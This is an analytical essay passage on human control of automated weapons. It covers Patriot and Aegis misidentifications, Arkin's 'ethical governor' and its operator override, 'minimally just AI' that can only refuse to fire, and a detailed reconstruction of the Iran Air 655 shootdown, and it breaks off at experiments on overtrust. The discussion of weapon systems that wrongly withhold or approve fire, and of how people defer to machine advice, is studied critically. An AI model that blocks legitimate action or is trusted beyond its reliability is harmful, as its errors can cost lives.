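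The Army's record since then gives little reason to trust training to prevent such mistakes. Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army added similar incidents to the training, taught operators to question the system's labels and put more people in a position to check an engagement. It did not lengthen the training substantially, and it still moved crews to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes still occurred, particularly when events departed from the planned scenario. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Simulators are least useful for preparing crews for that minute, because extreme situations are the hardest to rehearse. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon.

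Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita concede that a bad interface can mislead even highly trained airline pilots, and that people trained to be sceptical of a machine can still misread it under extreme stress.

A built-in defect also affects every user, including the tired and the badly trained. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship had touch-screen steering, and in backup mode crew members at different stations could take control, so the crew lost track of who was controlling which propeller. They were exhausted and had too little training on the system, and the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors". The designers had not consulted the Navy's own human-factors experts, and when the Navy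 asked its crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita credit this same navy with favouring human decisions in air defence.

Training helps least when the screen lacks information the crew needs. Sailors can learn in a course that IFF equipment sometimes fails, but they still won't know that a particular "unknown" is a friendly jet whose reply the ship has failed to process. At best, training can make them suspicious enough to check another source, if they have one and the time to use it.

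ARI goes too far when it argues that once a military fields a system, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". In 2003 Patriot units put their launchers on standby within days of the first shooting, and the Air Force changed who could authorise a shot soon after the second. Neither had to wait for new software. The best practical argument for the training-and-orders view is that orders can change this quickly. But people can also follow orders in name only. For about twenty years American rules required "positive human control" of such systems, and in Hawley's experience officials thought they had met this requirement if there was "a warm body" at the console.

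Davidovic raises a problem that affects both training and design. Suppose testers keep rejecting a program's correct identifications whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers may remove the misleading object from the screen, or train the operators to ignore it, until people and program agree. The test results improve, but the operators have learned not to hesitate near things that look like school buses, and may not hesitate near a real one. Passing such a test shows that a crew complies with the machine when the machine is right, but it is little evidence of what the crew will do when the machine is wrong.

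### What would count as a test

Ding proposes that an accident supports the design explanation if investigators can trace it to a known flaw in how the software was developed, and more training could not have dealt with that flaw. By the same reasoning, an accident supports the training explanation if well-trained crews cope with a flaw that other crews cannot.

Few accidents can be blamed on design alone or training alone. In 1991 a Patriot failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because its computer had run for so long that a timing error had built up. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often. Ding rightly presents this as a failure of development, but a clear order to restart the computer regularly might also have prevented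 it.

An experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers could randomly assign crews to the old display or an improved one, and to ordinary or much longer training. They could then test all four groups months later, when the crews were tired, using false tracks that the training had not covered. Kahn and Horowitz's position would be weaker if longer training made little difference to crews using the old display, and Ding's would be weaker if it nearly eliminated those crews' errors. Longer training might also help only the crews whose displays show them what they need, in which case there would be no general answer to whether training or design matters more. The Army's reforms after 2003 can't settle the question, because the Army changed the software, the oversight and the content of the training together, and barely changed the training's length.

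## The view that automation can make combat more humane

Soldiers sometimes break the law of war out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and a machine need not feel any of these. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, concludes that autonomous weapons could one day obey the law better than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfect. Critics of command systems worry that automation will damage operators' judgement, but Arkin questions how good that judgement was before automation.

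The most persuasive of Arkin's six reasons is that a robot need not protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot first at a car that fails to stop, but a robot could wait until the threat was certain, and if it waited too long the army would lose only a machine. Robots could also carry better sensors, combine more information and report crimes by the soldiers beside them. They could avoid *scenario fulfilment*, the habit of interpreting new information to fit an existing belief, which Liebhaber and Feher also saw in Aegis personnel.

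The shooting-down of the British Tornado in 2003 partly supports Arkin, because the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. An unmanned battery could have waited without risking a crew, though losing its radar could have exposed the troops it was defending. But the aircraft was misidentified by software, not because the crew were frightened or angry. There is no obvious reason why a robot relying on the same identification would have waited.

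### The survey of American troops

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey from the Iraq war. The Army's Surgeon General sent a mental health team to Iraq at the request of the commanding general there, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). It worked from late August to early October 2006 and, as Harben (2007) reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, was the first such team to examine ethics. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines anonymously. Arkin quotes these results:

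| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels.

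The survey is good evidence that anger and misconduct go together, but "mistreating" meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. The survey did not measure unlawful killing, which Arkin's machines are supposed to prevent. Most of the other answers concern attitudes. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That can't be true of everyone, given the 10% who admitted mistreatment, but it is a fair reason not to count opinions as crimes.

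Armies can also improve soldiers' conduct without robots. The Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct became more frequent as stress rose, so reducing stress might help. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes a study by Warner and colleagues in which ethics training during a deployment reduced the misconduct that troops reported. A robot should therefore have to outperform well-led, well-trained soldiers, not just the ones in this survey.

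The survey is less relevant to a ship's combat information centre. A marine who has lost a friend may hate the people in the next village, but the crews in the Patriot and Gettysburg shootings fired because they were mistaken, not because they wanted revenge.

### Inside the ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory tried to build the law of war into a weapon through a program called the *ethical governor*. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and works as follows:

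1. The weapon's control software identifies a target and proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It checks these statements against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it suppresses the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it suppresses the attack, because Arkin requires the mission to demand a lethal act and not merely allow it.
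5. It estimates the collateral damage from each available weapon and release point, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still destroy the target. If the damage is too great for the target's importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. It releases the attack only if it finds an acceptable combination.

The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected collateral damage is within the governor's limit for a target of that importance.

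The prototype rated each target's importance from 1 to 5. Level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 justified "low" damage, and level 5 justified even "high" damage. The designers invented these values for the demonstration, but a real governor would need a similar scale. Whoever set it would decide in advance how much harm to civilians to accept for each kind of target.

The laboratory tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one run, based on a 2006 incident, the drone detected enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor treated the cemetery as protected cultural property and suppressed the attack, as American commanders had chosen to do in the real case. In another run, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi,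 and it allowed the attack.

These runs show that the governor can apply its rules to facts it already has. Its designers assumed that a weapon could establish those facts, and Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. If the sensors misidentify a friendly jet as a missile with high confidence, no prohibition applies, and the governor will approve the shot. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project, so it was unclear whether the Pentagon would use the design.

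### The responsibility adviser

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the *responsibility adviser*, which is meant to establish who will be responsible for an attack before the weapon is deployed. The operator enters the date of their last training and chooses a mission that a superior has approved. The program then explains each obligation to use force, with relevant cases from the news, and the operator must accept them one by one. It does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

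A program of this kind addresses a real fault. It could have warned the Patriot crews of 2003 about the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, if someone had thought to include the warning. But a ticked box does not prove that the operator considered the advice. In the first trial, an experimenter playing a naive user confirmed that the program displayed the right rules, but this could not show whether the advice improves anyone's decisions. The typed name might even lead to the operator being blamed for faults in the software, a role Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

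The operator can also override the governor, but Arkin and colleagues make it much harder to force a shot than to stop one:

| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | The weapon holds fire |
| Do not fire | Override, with codes from two people | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | None | The weapon fires |
| Fire | Override by the operator alone | The weapon holds fire |

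To force a shot, the operator must read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and check it off. The second code should ideally come from the operator's immediate superior. The system reports the override to military lawyers. Stopping a shot requires no explanation. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wise to leave out the override to fire, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

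### A machine that may only withhold fire

That claim is wrong about the governor, because the weapon the governor controls proposes its own targets. Without the override, people can't force an unlawful shot, but the governor can still approve a mistaken one.

The claim is nearly right for a different kind of system, in which a person must order every attack and the machine can only block it. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott call this *minimally just AI*. The weapon would recognise a few things that nobody may attack, such as a building marked with a red cross or people who are surrendering, and would hold fire. Scholz and Galliott contrast it with a "maximally just" machine, which would also have to work out when an attack is right.

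A machine that can only refuse orders to attack never starts an attack that nobody ordered. It reduces wrongful attacks as long as people remain as careful as before. If 2% of the attacks that officers order are wrongful and the machine blocks half of those, wrongful attacks fall to 1% of orders. But if officers rely on the machine so much that more than 4% of the attacks they order are wrongful, wrongful attacks will exceed 2% of orders, the rate without the machine.

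Holding fire can also be a deadlier mistake than firing, because if the machine refuses to fire at a real missile, the people it was protecting may die. Letting a machine refuse to fire therefore suits attacks on fixed targets on land, where a wrong refusal may only delay the attack, better than it suits air defence. It would probably not have saved the Super Hornet that USS Gettysburg shot down, unless the machine could identify aircraft without relying on the ship's faulty equipment. An enemy could also exploit such a machine by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck, which is illegal but would not be difficult.

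### When robots may kill within just war theory

Arkin's argument depends on reducing civilian deaths, but many philosophers think a lower total is not enough. In *just war theory*, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, each civilian has a right not to be attacked, and saving others does not automatically justify violating it. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues that killing by robots is sometimes permissible even by this standard.

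The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. In his view, its designers could not have predicted the act, its commander could not have controlled it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Simpson and Müller reply that people who give weapons to child soldiers are responsible for what the children do with them, and that the same applies to people who deploy robots.

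They then compare a robot with a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, the reliability it ought to have. If the bridge collapses because an engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and if it collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, there may be nobody to blame. For a robot, public authorities would set how reliably it must spare civilians, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to keep within the conditions of use. Even if they all did so, some civilians might still die without anyone deserving blame.

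Simpson and Müller think using robots in combat could be acceptable if a force that includes them poses less risk to the other side's civilians than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows.

The obvious complaint is that robots protect one side's soldiers while the other side's civilians still face the danger. Simpson and Müller answer with an example that they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

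| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce the risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Put some people at greater risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce the risk unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Putting some people at greater risk saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but the million people who then face five times their original danger could reasonably object. Simpson and Müller argue that robots which meet their conditions are like a policy that reduces everyone's risk, because they make civilians safer too, although soldiers gain most.

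This works for civilians as a group, but a robot could be safer on average and still more dangerous to particular people, such as farmers whose bulldozers it mistakes for tanks. The farmers would be like the million people put at greater risk. Simpson and Müller accept that anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person affected. To be consistent, they should require the robot to be safer for each such group, which is harder to achieve and to test.

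### A commander's dirty hands

If a robot met these conditions, a commander who refused to use it might be responsible for avoidable deaths. Philosophers speak of *dirty hands* when a leader does harm to prevent something worse, and some guilt remains even though the choice was justified. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler extends the idea to refusal, arguing that a commander who keeps to a familiar human process when a more precise machine is available accepts foreseeable harm "for the sake of moral safety".

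Filler is right that refusing to use the machine has a downside, but describes it as both more precise and "less proven". A commander can't know that an unproven machine will spare civilians. Filler also says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. Both points can be true if the duty to use a machine begins only once there is good evidence that it works in similar conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it.

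In APA Blog's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that an autonomous weapon need only match human-controlled ones in obeying the law, because it would also spare soldiers trauma and guilt. Designers, testers, regulators and commanders would share the blame for its mistakes. Riesen thinks this is better than placing it all on one young soldier, much as mild pain for many people is better than agony for one.

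Cummings would regard this spreading of blame as a moral buffer. Riesen grants that such a buffer might make a drone pilot less careful, but says it cannot change how a machine behaves. The buffer could still affect how carefully people test the machine and choose where to send it.

Riesen also argues that robots could use non-lethal force where soldiers would have to kill to protect themselves. For example, a robot might disarm a civilian who carries a gun for protection. Riesen concedes that this argument applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles. Arkin's point about self-protection also applies to them, so the best argument for taking soldiers out of danger does not yet show that people should give up the decision to use force.

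### Rules that need interpretation

The ethical governor works only if engineers can translate the law into rules that a machine can apply. In *LAWS and the Law* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), Schieman (2024) gives three reasons why this is difficult. Legal rules range from exact instructions to broad principles, they contain words such as "reasonable" whose meaning depends on context, and they have to be read together. For instance, the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination.

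Schieman, who teaches at West Point, also describes a case that a governor could easily get wrong. The law protects medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement allowed troops to attack unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be helping the wounded, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. The decision to fire at one depends on the purpose of the protection and on what is happening nearby, not just on the missing emblem.

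A machine might not need to understand the law, however, if it behaves lawfully. Schieman has some sympathy with this reply, but notes that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct may learn a rule that only approximates the right one. It might learn to spare civilians in most situations but not all, and its users couldn't tell by looking inside it. Schieman wrote soon after the release of ChatGPT, and language models have since become much better at interpreting vague words like "reasonable". But a model that explains a rule well may still misapply it to an unfamiliar scene.

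Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proved that no program can always identify the morally better choice. In their example, a robot is guarding an engineer who may have hidden malicious code in a railway switch. It should release her only if the code is harmless. To be right every time, the robot would have to predict whether a given instruction in any program will ever run. A program that could do this could also predict whether any program will ever stop, which is impossible. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted.

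The proof is correct but has little bearing on the choice between soldiers and machines. It shows that no program can be right in every possible case, but Arkin asks only for one that does better than soldiers. A weapon can also hold fire whenever it has not reached an answer in time. Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better.

Schieman's objection is serious for a machine that decides when to attack. It matters less for minimally just AI, which needs only a few fairly concrete prohibitions and leaves the rest of the law to people. A weapon with this AI would fail to recognize the unmarked vehicle, but so would a weapon without the AI.

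### Approval and the question of who decided

The governor's approval means that the program found an obligation to attack, no encoded prohibition and an acceptable estimate of damage, but an officer may take it to mean that the attack is right. Filler warns that automated checks make it easier to mistake "certification for conscience". In the simulation with the taxi, for example, the governor approved a strike on a target of fairly low importance. An officer thinking about the people in the taxi might have waited for it to leave.

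Designers could reduce this danger by having the machine display only objections to an attack, never approvals. Officers might still come to treat the absence of an objection as approval, much as drivers assume a car is sound if no warning light is on.

Some critics would object even to a machine that reliably killed fewer civilians, because they think a person should make every decision to kill. Filler reports the view that being killed by an algorithm is an indignity, since it reduces the victim to a data point. Simpson and Müller reply that customs partly determine what counts as disrespect, and that people have grown used to killing by artillery. This may show that people will come to accept killing by algorithm, but not that they would be right to accept it. A better reply, if there is evidence that the machine is safer, is that most civilians would probably care more about surviving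 than about whether a person made the decision.

Minimally just AI largely avoids this objection because a person orders every attack. But if it wrongly blocks a shot at an incoming missile, people may die even though nobody chose to leave them undefended. The two-key override is little help to a crew with ninety seconds to act, since they would have to read the explanations, check off each rule and reach a superior. If the override were left out, as Arkin and colleagues suggest for their own system, whoever approved the design would already have decided that the people under the missile should bear the risk.

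## What the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows about design

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Cummings and Hew use the case as evidence that a badly designed system can mislead a capable crew, while others use it to argue that the crew should have trusted the machine. Both claims can be tested because the ship's Aegis system recorded what its radar detected and which buttons the operators pressed. It did not record the crew's conversations over the internal voice circuits.

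The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments when they approved it, but they disagreed about which mistakes mattered.

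### Seven minutes

The cruiser Vincennes was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter that morning, and at 10:13 local time the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on the boats. The captain, Will Rogers, thought the boats were the more urgent danger and relied on one officer, his air-warfare adviser, to tell him about aircraft. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

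| Time | What Aegis recorded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away | Flight 655 takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also use. Its transponder gives a civilian reply. An operator marks the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor has looked for the flight in the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship begins its radio warnings |
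| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military reply and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its regional commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles. An officer calls out that the aircraft may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand in acknowledgement |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire. By his later account, he asks what track 4474 is doing |
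| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Rogers turns the firing key. The first missile hits at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

At 10:20 a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. Rogers had known about the aircraft for only about three minutes and forty seconds when he decided to fire.

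Flight 655 was climbing normally inside its air corridor, about three miles from the centreline, and never descended before the missile hit. It had left 27 minutes late, so the timetable did not help the ship's crew recognise it.

### A military reply from the airport

IFF equipment sends coded queries in several modes. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, which air traffic controllers use, but only military aircraft use Mode II. American intelligence had linked the Mode II code 1100 to Iran's F-14s, and the identification supervisor reported that code.

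The investigators concluded that the reply probably came from a different aircraft:

1. The supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, using a control unit that accepts replies from a chosen distance.
2. He kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the unit went on accepting replies from around the airport, because an operator had to move that setting by hand.
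3. A layer of air near the sea surface was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have reached the ship.
4. The unit displayed the military code while the airliner's track was selected, and the supervisor took it for the airliner's reply.

Nobody identified the aircraft that replied, so this remains an inference, but it explains why the code appeared only briefly.

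Hew describes an error of symbols, in which the display put the military reply next to the airliner's symbol. The recorded data suggest that people did more to link the two than this implies. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track, which kept its civilian code, 6760, throughout. The military reply appeared on the control unit, whose readings did not always enter the track file. The supervisor connected the reply to the airliner's track, and another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. The officers watching that screen saw a colleague's conclusion displayed in the same way as radar information.

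This is still a design fault, and the inquiry recommended making the interrogator follow whichever track an operator selects. Crowe did not think the false reply was critical, because an attacker could use a civilian code or none, and Iranian fighters had given no replies during a battle in April. Crist thought the reply had produced a "positive, authoritative identification" that convinced the air-defence team. Crist's view fits the events better, because after the reply was reported, the crew addressed the aircraft as an Iranian fighter in warnings on the military frequency, and nearly everyone in the room treated it as one.

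### Track 4474

The second fault was that Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. This is known mainly from Rogers's own account, and *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, sets it out in detail. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, both detected the airliner soon after take-off. The Vincennes numbered it 4474, and the Sides eventually numbered it 4131. Aegis identified the two tracks as the same aircraft and kept 4131.

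The number 4474 was now free, and a destroyer in the Gulf of Oman assigned it to an American A-6 attack aircraft. A British warship joining the data network passed that track on to the Vincennes. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone apparently typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol. The answer described the A-6, which was flying at 459 knots and descending.

The ship's tapes support part of this. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. It was then 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet, so the number had moved to another aircraft. The US Department of Defense report denies that a track "crossover" occurred, but it means only that no two aircraft shared the number 4131. That doesn't contradict Rogers, whose account is about 4474.

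The tapes also make it unlikely that the mix-up explains most of the reports of descent. Track 4474 dropped out of the system forty seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by about 10:23:40. According to Crowe, Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45 and false ones after that. Some crew members remembered hearing of a descent earlier, when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away, and the A-6 may account for those reports. But nobody could have been reading the A-6's altitude in the last half-minute before the launch.

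Dotterway also makes a statistical argument. Across the recorded readings, the correlation between distance and altitude is weak, at −0.293, but it strengthens to −0.997 when the single reading for 4474 is removed. This confirms that the reading belongs to another aircraft, as its distance and direction already showed. The correlation does not show how many of the crew saw the reading.

The best argument for Rogers's account is that five people at separate consoles described a descent that never happened. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) reports that Navy medical specialists who visited the ship found it "highly implausible" that all five would misread their displays in the same way. However, the quotation comes from Rogers's own book, and Crowe doubted that the witnesses had reached their conclusion independently. They were using crowded voice circuits on which one man repeatedly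 called out the descent. If the others picked up the belief from him, their agreement adds little support to Rogers's account.

### The altitude on the screen

The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show live altitude. Each operator had a smaller readout that gave a selected track's altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. Cummings quotes a description of controllers comparing readings "in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator" during combat.

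The airliner was at 10,000 feet when it was 20 miles away and at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away. Anyone who looked twice and remembered the first altitude could have seen that it was climbing. The petty officer who coordinated tactical information had a readout that showed these altitudes, yet he called out that the airliner was descending. Crist could find no logical explanation for his reports and accepted the medical specialists' suggestion of scenario fulfilment. The petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, so he may have unconsciously rejected figures that did not fit.

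The inquiry also offers a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have misread distance as altitude, or called out distances that his listeners took for altitudes. The two numbers were unusually easy to confuse at that moment because the airliner was 12 miles away at about 12,000 feet. As it came closer, correct distances of "eleven, ten, nine" would have sounded like a rapid descent.

Other details fit this explanation. The petty officer reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate he would get by reading miles as thousands of feet. He also remembered the aircraft being at 10 miles and 10,000 feet when the missiles left. Scenario fulfilment may still have kept him from noticing the mistake. Confusing the numbers does not explain why several others remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The investigators traced one such memory to a reading taken 33 seconds after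 the missile hit, when the airliner was falling.

An arrow on the large screen would have contradicted the petty officer in front of everyone. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" there, and the investigators wanted an option to display altitude. But the air-warfare adviser already had the correct altitude available on his console and did not check it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Crist censured him by letter for failing to check. Crowe thought the captain and his senior officers had to be able to rely on their team, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

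### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. They cite this as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine.

The official record does not support the claim that the crew overrode a "civilian" label. The track was labelled only "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Crowe pointed out that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and its radar operators could not even tell how large a contact was. Aegis did record a civilian transponder code and a steady climb, both consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had also used civilian codes and sometimes followed airline routes.

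The crew did not show much distrust of machines either. The identification supervisor believed his control unit too readily, which is closer to automation bias. The adviser fits Kahn and colleagues' claim better, since he trusted his colleagues' reports over his own console, but he had every reason to think they were reading from their own consoles. A weaker version of the claim is sound, because the investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if the data in Aegis had been his only source.

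Cummings overstates the case in the other direction by presenting it as the investigation's finding that inadequate and overly complex displays caused the accident. The investigators wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and suggested that stress, fixation on one task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". They recommended better displays but did not name the existing ones as the cause. Cummings could still be right about the displays, since a badly designed system can work as its designers intended.

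The official explanation also became firmer without new evidence. Roberts traces how the inquiry's "may have" became "clearly contributed" in October 1988, when five psychologists testified to Congress about the role of failures of judgement under intense stress. They relied on the inquiry's report and the comments attached to it. Congress then paid for a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which later produced redesigned displays. The stress was surely real, given the gun battle, but nobody had shown which errors it caused.

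### What a different display would have changed

The psychologist Gary Klein listed fifteen problems that led to the shooting. Hew concentrates on three that Klein judged to have had a high impact, one concerning the interrogator and two concerning the confusion with the A-6. Better equipment could have dealt with all three. It could also have made the false descent much harder to believe, but several other problems would have remained:

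| Problem | Would better equipment have removed it? |
|---|---|
| The military reply from the airport | Yes, if the interrogator had followed the selected track |
| The confusion over track 4474 | Yes, if the system had announced the change or kept the old number out of use |
| The reports of descent | Probably, with a clear sign on the large screen |
| The unanswered warnings | No. They did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant, and the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency |
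| The late departure | Only with live information from air traffic control |
| The division of work | No. The adviser was also handling radio reports, and an inexperienced officer had taken over the post that should have checked the air picture |
| The battle with the gunboats | No |

Removing the first three problems might not have saved the airliner. The track would still have been an "assumed enemy", coming straight at the ship from an airfield that fighters used. Crowe thought that a correct report of its altitude would probably not have been decisive, whereas Crist thought the false report "may have been pivotal". Rogers's adviser had asked to fire, but at 20 miles Rogers waited because the ship had detected no electronic emissions to confirm that the aircraft was a fighter. This gives some support to Crist, since Rogers might have waited again if he had heard that the aircraft was still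 climbing.

David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, had heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14, but he judged that it was not a threat because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and he had detected no emissions. His better decision suggests that the wrong label did not determine what a captain would do. The comparison is only partial, because Carlson was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for him. The U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* reports that he saw the shooting as the "horrifying climax" to Rogers's aggressiveness. Roberts notes that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters at the time, although it claimed in its warnings to be in international waters, and no change to a display would have corrected a decision to take the ship there.

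The Sides had a failure of its own. At about 10:21, two of its crew decided that the aircraft was a commercial flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it. The Sides did not have Aegis, so a crew can lose a correct identification even without that system's displays.

A single disaster cannot show how often such faults mislead a crew. American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. The interrogator and the numbering system may have produced harmless false readings on other days, but nobody examined those days second by second. The case is good evidence that the faults existed and that a crew under pressure might not catch them, but poor evidence that they were the main cause.

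### Flight 752

Iran itself later shot down an airliner. On 8 January 2020, a Revolutionary Guard air-defence crew near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had not closed its airspace to airliners.

Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved their mobile missile system and failed to realign it with north, leaving an error of 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport to the north-west therefore seemed to be approaching from the south-west. The operator reported the target but received no reply, and fired without the permission his orders required.

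If this account is right, the fault resembles the one in the Vincennes's interrogator. In both cases a person had to correct a setting by hand, and the resulting information looked the same whether the setting was right or wrong. A system that compared its own picture with the known positions of airliners could have exposed the error. But the evidence is much weaker than for Flight 655, where investigators could check the crew's account against detailed recordings. A Canadian government forensic team concluded in 2021 that Iran had not supported important parts of its explanation with evidence. The team found no sign that the shooting was premeditated, and held senior Iranian officials responsible as well as the crew. Closing the airspace that night would have kept the airliner on the ground, regardless of what the operator saw on his screen.

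## Do people defer to machines about whom to kill, and feel less responsible?

Investigators of a shooting can establish that someone followed a wrong report, but not how often people do so or whether a machine sways them more than a colleague would. Experimenters can test both by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Two such experiments with simulated military targets seem to contradict each other, because people deferred to the machine most of the time in one and rarely in the other.

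### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 558 people play the operator of an armed drone. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

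The robot agreed with participants half the time and disagreed half the time, at random, although it had told them it could process such images but might make mistakes. Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was right.

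| | Study 1, students in a laboratory | Study 2, adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

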